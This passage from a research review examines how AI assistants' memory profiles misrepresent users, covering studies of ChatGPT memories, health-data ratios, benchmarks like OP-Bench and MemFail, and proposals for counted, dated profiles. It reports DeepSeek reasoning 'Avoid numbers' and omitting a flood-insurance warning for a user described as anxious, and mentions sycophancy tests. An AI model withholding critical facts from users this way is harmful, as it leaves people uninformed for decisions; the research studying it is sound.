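Calculating a representation ratio requires the share of emotional material in both the conversations and the notes, but Dash and colleagues did not measure the share in the conversations. The 80 people were among the 300 donors described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). Mental health, including relationship advice, was the topic of 5.7% of that group's conversations, and people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 14.2% of exchanges. Among ChatGPT users in general, Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

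| Possible measure of emotional material | Share | Ratio if emotions make up 7.3% of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about relationships and personal reflection, all users | 1.9% | 3.8 |
| Conversations about mental health, 300 donors | 5.7% | 1.3 |
| Exchanges with ChatGPT as a companion, 300 donors | 14.2% | 0.5 |

Depending on the measure, the same notes could therefore contain almost four times their fair share of emotion or only half of it. None of the three measures matches the notes well, since they count messages, conversations and exchanges, and all three include people whose notes were not part of the study. The companion figure also includes a lot of role-play, so a quarrel between fictional characters could raise it.

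Dash and colleagues had access to the conversations, so they could have settled this by labeling every message as emotional or not and comparing how often each kind led to a note. The closest they came was having other models imitate ChatGPT's note-writing on messages for which ChatGPT had written no note. Psychological content appeared in 55% to 59% of the imitated notes, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's own. But the researchers had first removed messages without personal data, so the remaining ones were probably more personal than average. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT doesn't seek out psychological material.

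### Comparing memories with conversations about health

Researchers have measured both shares for health. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, collected 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 766 of these people, they also collected 7,051 memories that ChatGPT had saved. ChatGPT had saved about 95% of these memories, too, without an explicit request. They used Llama-3.3-70B to classify the conversations and the memories with the same instructions.

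Health information appeared in 21% of the conversations and 41% of the memories, a representation ratio of 1.9. But the ratio varied greatly between types of information.

| Type of health information | Share of conversations | Share of memories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or occupation, as context | 8.4% | 25.6% | 3.0 |
| Diet, exercise, sleep and supplements | 5.4% | 7.0% | 1.3 |
| Symptoms | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.5 |
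| Names of clinics, hospitals or doctors | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.5 |
| Stigmatized conditions | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.1 |
| Medical record numbers and similar identifiers | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.7 |
| Living conditions that affect health | 0.1% | 1.2% | 9 |

Most of the overall increase came from details such as age and occupation, which are useful in later conversations but rarely striking. Symptoms had half the share that their frequency would predict, while stigmatized conditions, including mental illness, sexually transmitted infections and drug use, had about the predicted share. The highest ratio, for living conditions, is based on 83 memories and a tiny share of the conversations.

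These figures don't support Zaman and Hoque's conclusion that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. The classifier also scored the privacy risk of each text from 1 to 5, and it gave a 4 or 5 to 3.6% of the conversations and 3.6% of the memories.

Even the doubling of health information may not be real. The classifier gave 82% of the memories the lowest risk score, which it was instructed to give only to text with no personal health data. By that measure, health appeared in only 18% of memories, slightly less often than in conversations. The classifier probably labeled many ordinary notes about someone's age or job as health information.

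The method may also have made serious material look rarer in the memories than it was. It gave each text only the label with the highest privacy risk. A long conversation that mentions both a user's age and a rash counts under symptoms, while a memory that keeps only the age counts under age. The ratio for symptoms would therefore be low even if ChatGPT picked one of the two facts at random.

### How one question becomes an interest

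Even when an assistant selects episodes in fair proportion, its notes may not describe them fairly. One user in the study by Dash and colleagues asked ChatGPT what Schopenhauer had meant by a single sentence. ChatGPT saved a note that the user was "exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject and its implications for knowledge". GPT-4o, used in the study to check the notes, rated this note as a logical inference. But it had seen only that one message, so the rating doesn't show whether the user ever asked about Schopenhauer again. If not, the note made a question that may have taken a minute look like a continuing project. The invented user who once asked whether life has meaning could easily get a similar note.

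Another user wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana," and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this note as weakly supported. The note is probably a good guess, though the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. People made a similar inference in Morewedge and Todorov's experiment when they predicted that a woman who had chosen one pink pen would choose another.

Neither request was emotional, so a model can turn an episode into a trait even when the episode isn't vivid. These examples also complicate the finding that ChatGPT prefers lasting information. "User likes Nirvana" would count as a desire, and Dash and colleagues treated desires as relatively durable. But the category depends on how ChatGPT worded the note, not on how long the desire lasted, so a system that describes passing requests as preferences will appear to store mostly durable information.

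Zaman and Hoque found the same change in notes about illness. One example read, "User experiences a persistent dry cough", and went on to mention a low fever in the evenings. The researchers had altered details to protect privacy but tried to keep the wording. Such a note could still describe a two-week cough in the present tense years later. In the memories they studied, ChatGPT may therefore have selected symptoms less often than their frequency would predict, yet made the ones it kept sound permanent.

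Most notes stayed close to what users had written. GPT-4o, given the user's history, rated 77% of the notes as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Dash and colleagues also reported that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in the user's own words. That figure is based on how many of a note's words appear anywhere in the user's history, and it falls to 47% when notes are compared only with the message that prompted them. The history also included earlier notes, so one mistaken note could make the next seem better supported.

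### One person's summary

In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on a user's past chats as well as its saved notes. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes asking it to print its summary of him. He had worried that silly conversations, such as one where he told ChatGPT to pretend to be a Russian walrus, would have too much influence. After reading the summary, he decided that the model had "quite good taste" in what it included.

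The profile mentioned the walrus and a highly dramatic pelican only as examples of the playful style he sometimes asked for. Much longer passages covered his programming, his calculations of environmental impact and his cooking. Many entries gave a range of dates, and some recorded that a subject had come up several times. An entry such as "User likes Nirvana" doesn't show when or how often the subject came up.

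The summary also called him an avid birdwatcher who was particularly fond of pelicans. He replied that he had other interests too. It isn't clear whether the summary mentioned pelicans because they are memorable or because he had often talked about them.

A less colorful fact, the name of the town where Willison lives, caused more trouble. When he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign with the town's name. Even a dull fact can intrude on later conversations simply because it is stored. His account covers one unusually technical user, and he relied on ChatGPT's own statement that the text it printed was complete.

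Individual memories are now harder for outsiders to check. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026, ChatGPT showed users a summary by default instead of separate notes, and the data users could download no longer seemed to include the notes. Researchers may therefore have to reconstruct what a memory contains. In the MemAudit study of June 2026, past episodes were the hardest content to recover, so an audit could understate how much of a profile is about events in the user's life.

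### Profiles from listening and viewing

Some services build profiles from what people play or watch. A listening history seldom contains a dramatic statement about the listener, but a few unusual choices can still stand out. In 2025 the music service Deezer ran a user study of taste profiles that language models had written from people's listening histories. Listeners can spot errors in their own profiles that a comparison with the log would miss. For example, if someone plays lullabies every night for a baby, a profile that calls them a lover of lullabies matches the log but may still be wrong.

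A 2026 survey about video platforms found that users were dissatisfied partly because platforms drew inferences from sporadic activity. Someone who watches three videos about fixing a boiler, for example, may not want the platform to treat plumbing as one of their hobbies. Inferring a hobby from those videos is the same mistake as in the note about Schopenhauer, and it again requires no emotional content. Complaints are a poor measure of how often this happens, because people notice a strange inference more readily than a correct one.

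### A passing remark about anxiety

Unlike donated data, an experiment lets researchers control what a user reveals. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models a chat about an everyday task, such as organizing a garage or planning a dinner menu. In it, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Each model then wrote notes about any lasting facts, preferences or circumstances worth remembering, with the option of writing none.

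Three models recorded the remark every time, GPT-6 Luna in 99% of cases, and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 78%. Without the remark, such notes appeared in 0% to 5% of cases. One of GPT-6 Luna's notes began, "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult".

Saving the remark may have been reasonable. The user had described a general tendency, so the models did not have to infer one from a single bad day. The remark was also probably the most informative thing the user said about themselves in a chat about a garage. To test the effect of vividness, Cahyono would have needed to compare it with a remark about an equally lasting but duller trait, such as being left-handed.

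The next experiment tested whether the notes affected later answers. The models answered 100 questions on other subjects, each with two or three critical facts that the user needed to know. For example, someone who asks where to put a generator during a storm needs a warning about carbon monoxide. Two other models checked the answers, and a fact counted as missing only if both agreed. The table shows how much more often answers lacked at least one critical fact after the chat with the remark.

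| Model | Notes that recorded the remark | Increase over memory with only basic facts | Increase over the same chat without the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 14 points | 3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 7 points | 8 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 100% | 7 points | 3 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 5 points | 4 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 3 points | 4 points |

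The first comparison, in which the remark looks harmful for most of the models, also includes the effect of having any earlier chat in memory. For Gemini, a chat without the remark raised the share of incomplete answers from 16% to 27%, and adding the remark raised it only to 29%. In the fairer comparison, between chats with and without the remark, the effect was clear only for DeepSeek. The result for Claude Haiku 5.5 was borderline, and the results for the other three models were not statistically significant.

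DeepSeek's written reasoning helps explain its result. In a related test, Cahyono put a description of the user as anxious and bad with numbers directly into memory. In 78% of cases, DeepSeek's reasoning then included a decision to leave something out because of the user, compared with 1% without the description. When asked about buying a house near a river, DeepSeek wrote "Avoid numbers, just types" in its reasoning, and its answer left out that flood insurance usually takes effect only after 30 days.

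That description had much less effect on DeepSeek and Gemini in a longer memory, which is more like a real profile. When Cahyono compared it with three irrelevant lines, it made DeepSeek's answers incomplete 12 percentage points more often and Gemini's 10 points more often. Among 18 ordinary entries, the increases were 3 and 2 points, and neither was significant, though GLM still showed an increase of 9 points. Ordinary entries may therefore weaken the influence of a striking one, much as irrelevant details weakened people's predictions in experiments on the dilution effect.

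### Writing the important points first

Cahyono also tested a two-stage method for restoring the missing facts. The model first lists one to three points the user must know, using the question and the user's circumstances but not their personality or preferences. It then sees the full profile and writes a simple answer that must include those points. The alternative was a one-line instruction never to leave out information that could change the user's decision.

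In this test, the memory described an anxious user who prefers short answers, and the user also asked the model to keep it simple. The table shows the percentage of answers that left out at least one critical fact.

| Model | Basic facts only | Profile and request | With the instruction | With two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 68 | 58 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 47 | 31 | 19 |
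| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 37 | 26 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 26 | 26 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 23 | 13 | 10 |

The two-stage answer worked better than the instruction for every model except Claude Haiku 5.5, where the difference was too small to be reliable. The two-stage answer did not bring any model back to its original level. The instruction mainly led the models to add a note that they had left something out.

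Much of the loss in this test probably came from the request for short answers rather than from overweighting a remark. Cahyono did not try the two-stage method with the models' own notes. The method should help there too, because its first stage does not use what the notes say about the user's personality, but the effect might be small because those notes did less damage.

### Character or circumstances?

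When people explain someone else's behavior, they tend to give too much weight to character and too little to the situation. Psychologists call this the *fundamental attribution error*. A model with the same tendency would describe someone who shouted during a house move as short-tempered rather than exhausted.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases. Each test compared a model's answers to two slightly different versions of a business decision and produced a score from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.18 for the fundamental attribution error, 0.13 for the availability heuristic, and 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier. These are old models, and managers' decisions are very different from descriptions of a person's life.

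A second test gave models short statements about success or failure, such as that someone had failed a programming class. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, offered three models four explanations, namely effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. They measured the preference for personal explanations as

*d* = (*p*(effort) + *p*(ability)) − (*p*(difficulty) + *p*(luck)),

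where each *p* is the probability the model gives to that explanation. If a model gives 40% to effort, 30% to ability, 20% to difficulty and 10% to luck, *d* is 0.4.

The two larger models, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, tended to explain success and failure by effort and ability, while the smallest, Aya-Expanse-8B, tended to explain them by difficulty and luck. Overall, the models tended to credit people for success and blame circumstances for failure, which would make a profile too favourable. However, the explanations varied with the gender, nationality, race and religion suggested by the person's name.

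The statements contained no information about the circumstances, so no explanation was correct. Raj and colleagues measured what models assume when given almost no context, whereas a profile writer may have hundreds of pages of it.

Models respond to circumstances when they are told about them. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models how responsible and how blameworthy people in stories were. The stories varied whether someone acted freely, knew what would happen or could have prevented it. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two buildings without knowing that workers are inside one of them. A platoon leader who knows this chooses that building, and a soldier carries out the order.

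The models partly agreed with two psychology experts, and larger models agreed more. Yu and colleagues also changed the internal activity of some models to strengthen or weaken the signal for a factor such as acting freely. For some factors, this shifted the models' judgments in the direction psychological theory predicts. But judging how much to blame a soldier for one act is different from judging the soldier's character.

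Adding context may also reduce the bias. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) reports that Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma classified social media messages better, and explained behavior with less bias, when the prompt included the user's goal and the message's context. A memory note that includes "shouted at the movers" but not "after two nights without sleep" lacks the kind of information that helped.

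### Are models blind to passing states?

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, argued that models overlook how much the same person changes between situations. They took three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 people, each from a different community, and used GPT-4o to estimate 26 psychological characteristics from each post. They then calculated

trait share = Var(trait)/(Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)),

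where Var is the amount of variation from each source. About 26% of the variation was between people and 74% was between posts by the same person.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out that the 74% includes measurement noise as well as states. There may be a lot of noise, because when Harry and colleagues used two methods to extract information from the posts, the resulting scores for the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06.

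The researchers also acknowledged that their estimate of the variation between people includes sampling error. With three posts per person, the average of three random scores has one third the variance of a single score. Without a correction for this, even random scores would give a trait share of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 25%, almost exactly what they found. The scores were not entirely random, since posts in a community for suicidal people showed more neuroticism, as expected. But Fleeson's repeated reports from the same people are much better evidence that behavior varies from one moment to the next.

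Harry and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two smaller models 127 questions along with one of six descriptions of the user. One described the user as distressed and vulnerable, for example, and another as driven and assertive. Adding any description changed the answers, but the choice of description made little difference, so the researchers called the models "state-blind".

The experiment doesn't fully support that name. The models read descriptions of types of people, not records of someone who was distressed one week and calm the next, so they could not confuse a temporary state with a lasting trait. Many of the questions also came from opinion surveys, and being anxious need not change a user's answer about politics.

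Harry and colleagues measured how similar whole answers were in meaning, so their results don't necessarily conflict with Cahyono's, where a description of an anxious user did change what some models left out. Two long answers about buying a house can score as nearly identical even if only one mentions the 30-day wait for flood insurance.

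## What harm can a skewed profile do, and how can it be corrected?

A skewed profile does harm when a model uses it to answer a question, or when someone relies on it to guess what the user would choose. The harm can be hard to see. Cahyono found that DeepSeek left facts out of its answers after a user had mentioned being anxious. Nothing in those answers showed that anything was missing.

### How memories get into unrelated answers

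Hu, Long and colleagues tested how often assistants use memories where they don't belong in *OP-Bench* (2026). They started from long conversations by 20 people and used language models to write 1,700 questions that might lead an assistant to overuse its stored memories. Human reviewers checked every question.

In 418 of the questions, the right answer needs no personal information. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and an answer that mentions cooking loses points. Another 882 questions cover different aspects of a user's interests, and an assistant loses points if its answers are too similar. The other 400 test *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or fairness, for example by always taking the user's side in a moral dilemma.

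The researchers tested six models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Memory lowered the overall score in every case, by 26.2% to 61.1%. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini. A value of 100 would mean no overuse.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Questions that only seem related to the user | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 83.1 |
| Plain search (RAG) | 77.6 | 59.0 | 56.0 |
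| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 46.3 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 41.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 40.5 |

A model without memory has no stored personal details to bring up, so its near-perfect scores in the first two columns are not a realistic target. The differences between memory systems are more informative. MemU and MemOS, which do more to summarize and organize information about a user, did worse than plain search. Overuse of memories did not always rise with recall, however. MemOS scored 78 on a separate test of recall and plain search scored 49, but Mem0 scored only 6 and still overused memories more than plain search did.

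Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems retrieved entries even when nothing they had stored was relevant. The models then gave each piece of text from memory, on average, more than twice as much attention as each piece of the user's question. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer, but the comparison with models without memory leaves little doubt that the memories changed the answers.

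*OP-Bench*'s results suggest that an overly prominent note will also affect conversations unrelated to it, although the paper did not vary how well the memories represented the user. If the invented user's profile opened with a note about the meaning of life, an assistant might add a remark about finding purpose to an answer about a spreadsheet formula.

*OP-Bench* also tested five ways of filtering or condensing the retrieved memories before the model answered. Some improved the benchmark score by up to 20%, but these often reduced recall, by up to 8.5%. The methods that preserved recall improved the score by at most 6.7%. Filtering for relevance also wouldn't fix a skewed profile, because a note can be relevant to a question and still exaggerate how often something happened.

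### Why revealing material may not predict choices

An assistant might also use a profile to make decisions on someone's behalf. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested how well a model can predict a particular person's choices. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten core questions on subjects such as fears, values and emotional vulnerability, then three to five follow-ups about whatever seemed unclear, inconsistent, emotionally charged or especially characteristic.

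Each participant then answered 25 dilemmas that had no correct answer, such as whether to divide a reward equally or by contribution. GPT-5 predicted their answers from different parts of the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 0.392 |
| GPT-5 with the ten core answers | 0.395 |
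| GPT-5 with the full transcript | 0.400 |
| GPT-5 with a summary of the interview | 0.388 |

None of these differences is reliable. Given an hour of personal disclosure, GPT-5 did no better than guessing the most common answer every time. The study is small, but its results make an improvement of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

The interviews helped GPT-5 guess people's personality type. Participants had reported their Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories from a popular questionnaire, and could name two if they were unsure. With two guesses per person, GPT-5 named a matching type for 33% of participants from the core answers alone and for 54% with the follow-ups added. The follow-ups raised its accuracy on the dilemmas by only half a percentage point.

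To find out why, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts without seeing participants' answers or GPT-5's predictions. For each person and each of 17 multiple-choice dilemmas, it looked for anything that would change a careful reader's mind about what the person would choose. It found such evidence in 52% of cases. In those cases, the option the evidence favored matched the person's choice 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time. A model from a different company got similar results.

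Much of what people said about themselves was therefore relevant to a dilemma but did not settle it. Someone who says that loyalty matters most to them might protect a friend who has stolen from a club, or might report the friend out of loyalty to the club. The statement's likelihood ratio for either choice could be close to 1, even though it sounds revealing.

This may also explain the result for personality types. Interviews and personality questionnaires both record how people describe themselves, so one can help predict the other even if neither predicts what people do. A profile full of personal disclosures could likewise seem accurate because readers recognize the person in it.

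The study did not compare emotional passages with dull ones, so it doesn't show that vivid material in particular is uninformative. The choices may also have been hard to predict from any description, since five pairs of dilemmas posed the same trade-off in two forms and participants answered consistently on only 33% of these pairs. Su and colleagues advise against letting an assistant built from such interviews make value-laden decisions without checking with the person.

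A profile may predict people's actions better if it is based on records of what they do. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) compared descriptions that models inferred from people's behavior with descriptions based on interviews, demographics and personality tests. The inferred descriptions predicted people's actions at least as well as the others on most measures. Part of the advantage may come from their format, which was closer to the format of the prediction task.

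### Is the original record better than a summary?

If summaries lose important information, a model could work from the original record instead, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Su and colleagues say earlier research showed that "raw history beats summaries". In their own study, however, the summary did only slightly worse than the ten core answers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

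Among the papers they cite, *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) provides the best support. It used survey data from 500 people in Germany. Three models predicted each person's answers to 183 questions from either the person's other answers or a written summary of them. Using the original answers rather than the summary improved accuracy by 6.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.2 for Ministral 3, but by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points for Qwen 3. The original answers hardly helped the models predict who would score higher than whom, and with all the data included they took up 2.8 times as many tokens as the summary.

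A summary can lose the strength of a person's answer. When asked whether she gets annoyed when others take attention away from her, one participant chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. The summary reduced this to "does not react annoyed", so a model could no longer determine how strongly she had rejected the statement.

In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, GPT-4.1-mini also predicted answers more accurately from the full text of a person's record (71.7%) than from a summary (68.0%).

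But Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, found the reverse with 100 people from the same dataset. Their profiles had separate sections for a person's background, decision-making style and preferences. Two small GPT-5.4 models predicted answers about 1.2 percentage points more accurately from these profiles than from the full transcript. Most of the gain came from the preferences section and depended largely on questions about prices. Su and colleagues cite an earlier paper by the same researchers, among other papers, perhaps because they also claim in that sentence that structure matters more than volume.

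Survey answers are compact, and researchers choose the questions, whereas most of a chat history is irrelevant to any particular question. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, used messier records than survey answers to predict which comments would change a user's mind on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The table shows F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the persuasive comments and wrongly flags few others.

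| Information about the user | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| General profile (three methods) | 0.26–0.32 | 0.31–0.41 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Relevant posts, not summarized | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Profile written for this question from relevant posts | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

For two of the three models, a general profile and the relevant posts without a summary were both worse than no profile. The best method searched the user's history for relevant posts and then wrote a new profile for each question. It cost 6 to 13 times less per question than many of the methods that summarize the whole history.

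Park and colleagues had trained the search and the profile writer for this task, so the advantage doesn't come only from having the original posts. GPT-4o mini also ranked comments by persuasiveness slightly better with no profile than with any of the profiles. The results still give a good reason to keep the record. A system with the record can write a new profile for each purpose, while one with only a general profile is limited to what seemed important when it wrote that profile.

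### What memory systems lose when they condense

Keeping every conversation also protects against errors in the notes. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems go wrong when they condense a conversation, store the result or retrieve it later. In one example, "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts", which no longer shows how dangerous the allergy is.

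One of their tests places a conditional rule in a short essay. In one case, a character named Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes recorded that he builds automatons and tracks his motivation on a chart, but left out the threshold. Given a motivation of 5 out of 10, the model predicted that he probably wouldn't begin a full build but might do a small related task. In a harder version, the essay spreads the rule over three sentences, and all four memory systems lost or changed important details.

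Using a stronger model inside the memory system generally did not help. The essays were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. But a system that drops "only when" could also drop "once" from a note about the meaning of life.

Garg and colleagues also tested a system that stored every conversation word for word. It did best on the conditional rules, because it had condensed nothing, but worst when an answer required facts from several conversations. It also used more tokens than most of the other systems. The original record is therefore good for checking what the user said about the meaning of life, but a search that returns a few conversations can't show that the other 199 were about something else.

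### Counting before writing

A model could avoid this problem by counting the episodes before it writes, but some profiling prompts make that less likely. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) includes a prompt for describing a person from their ChatGPT messages in at most 20 lines, each with a distinct insight. The prompt mentions recurring topics, but a model following it could still give one line to 110 conversations about spreadsheets and another to the single conversation about meaning.

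In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested a prompt that tells the model to work out how many reviews out of the total are positive and how many are negative, then write a summary that reflects those numbers. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people reasoned better about "10 out of 100 cases" than about abstract probabilities. Huang and colleagues tried the prompt on sets of 8 product reviews or 30 political tweets, some evenly divided and others split 75% to 25%.

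On one measure of fairness, the basic prompt made GPT-4o-mini fairer but made GPT-4o and both Llama models less fair. The prompt worked better when it also told the model to think step by step. In one set of results for GPT-4o-mini, this combination reduced the share of unfair summaries only from 55.2% to 51.4%. Current models often reason before they answer, so the step-by-step version is probably the better guide to how they would respond.

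Huang and colleagues note that earlier researchers gave models the correct proportions, which is often impossible because nobody has counted. An assistant could do the counting by having a model label each conversation by topic when it ends and ordinary software add up the labels. This would avoid the errors models make when they count many items at once. The profile writer would then receive a list such as "cooking: 50 of 200". *REFER* supports this proposal only indirectly, because it tested opinions in two categories, not a person's record with many topics.

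Labeling every conversation requires an extra step for each one, and small errors can badly distort the counts for rare topics. Suppose one of 200 conversations is about the meaning of life and 110 are about spreadsheets and email. If the model has a 1% chance of wrongly labeling any other conversation as being about the meaning of life, it would make about two such mistakes, raising the count from one to about three. The same error rate would add only about one conversation to the 110 about spreadsheets and email. The system could correct most of this distortion with little extra work by rereading the few conversations under each rare label.

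### Attaching dates, counts and sources

Each claim in a profile could also include the number of conversations that support it, their dates and links to them. A later model could then see whether a claim is based on one evening or a whole year of conversations, and reread the originals if the claim seemed doubtful.

Some researchers already have models cite the evidence behind a profile. In the study by Ye and colleagues, one set of instructions requires the model to cite the survey questions behind a claim and to label anything it infers. In one task in *Vela* (2026), models must summarize a user's recurring product preferences, cite the supporting records and distinguish browsing from completed purchases. Neither study compared profiles with and without sources, so neither shows that sources make a profile more proportionate.

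Software can check whether a quotation appears in the record, but not whether it supports the claim. The interview study shows how easily a reader can find support after the fact. When the auditing model knew the participants' answers and GPT-5's predictions, it found relevant evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but only 15% of the wrong ones. When it judged the transcripts without that knowledge, it found evidence about equally often for both. A memory system should therefore save the source when it writes a claim, because a model that looks for a source later will probably find something that seems to fit.

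With invented dates, a profile of the user with 200 conversations might read:

> This user had 200 conversations between January and December 2025. Of these, 110 were about spreadsheets and email, 50 about cooking and 36 about home repairs. Three, all on June 8 and 9, were about a quarrel with their sister. In one, on September 14, the user asked whether life has meaning.

The question about meaning still takes up about a quarter of the profile, but a reader can now see that it came up once and that the quarrel lasted at most two days in the record. This information adds 17 words. In a stored version, each number would also link to the conversations behind it, which takes more storage but doesn't lengthen the text a model has to read.

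Even when a profile includes counts, such as "in one" before the question about meaning, a model might still give that question too much weight when it answers. Researchers could test this by giving models the same profile with and without the counts and comparing how often meaning comes up in answers to unrelated questions.

### Letting users correct the profile

Some errors are visible only to the user. The record may never show that the sisters reconciled, or that a question about the meaning of life was for a philosophy class. Counts and dates would make such errors easier to correct. A user can easily confirm "asked once, on September 14", but to check "is searching for meaning in life" they have to judge a theory about themselves.

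A correction has to replace the old claim. *MemFail* lists keeping an outdated fact as one way memory systems fail. The correction also has to remain in effect after the next update. If a user deletes "has a difficult relationship with their sister" but the three conversations stay in the record, the system might write the same sentence again a week later. It should therefore save the correction itself and apply it whenever it rewrites the profile.

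The main drawback of asking users to correct their profiles is that it takes their time, and many will never look. Those who do will notice a strange claim more easily than a missing one, and some may remove an embarrassing fact that matters for their safety. This is all reasoning about how correction should work, not evidence that it makes profiles more proportionate, so a system shouldn't rely on users to fix a skew it could have avoided.

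### Facts that a profile must always keep

One objection to proportional profiles is that they would bury the facts that matter most. If the invented user had mentioned a severe nut allergy in one conversation, a strictly proportional 49-word profile would give it about a quarter of a word. A rule that drops topics supported by only one conversation would leave the allergy out entirely.

A system could avoid this by keeping the description of the user proportional and adding a separate list of facts whose omission could cause serious harm, however rarely they came up. An entry might read:

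> Severe nut allergy. On February 3, 2025, the user wrote, "I'm severely allergic to nuts." Not yet confirmed. Check before suggesting food.

The user's exact words preserve the severity, which a summary might drop. "Not yet confirmed" allows for the possibility that the user was joking or role-playing, and the assistant can find out by asking the next time the user wants a recipe.

A crisis is harder to handle because it can pass. If a user mentioned suicidal thoughts in one conversation, a system that forgot this could miss a serious risk. But the entry "the user is suicidal" could be false a month later, and it would badly misrepresent a year of conversations that were mostly about spreadsheets. The entry should include the date of the conversation, the user's own words, anything later conversations reveal about how they were doing, and a date for review.

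The list would need limits on when a model receives it, since the *OP-Bench* results suggest that a model might otherwise bring up the crisis while fixing a spreadsheet. But limits that are too strict could withhold entries the model needs. For example, a request for help planning a party might not mention food, but the assistant would still need the allergy entry. It may be safest to make the allergy available whenever food could be involved, and to show the crisis entry only when the user seems distressed or asks for something that could be dangerous to someone at risk.

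Whether a fact goes on the list should depend on what could go wrong without it, not on how moving the conversation was. The question about the meaning of life wouldn't qualify on its own, because an assistant could give safe advice without knowing about it. Without this rule, the list could fill with emotional episodes and become a second skewed profile.

This separate list is also a proposal. The closest evidence is Cahyono's finding that models omitted fewer critical facts when they wrote those facts down before seeing the user's full profile. A direct test would give a model a record with one mention of an allergy and one emotional conversation, then ask for both a recipe and a general description of the user. In every recipe, the model should account for the allergy and ignore the emotional conversation.
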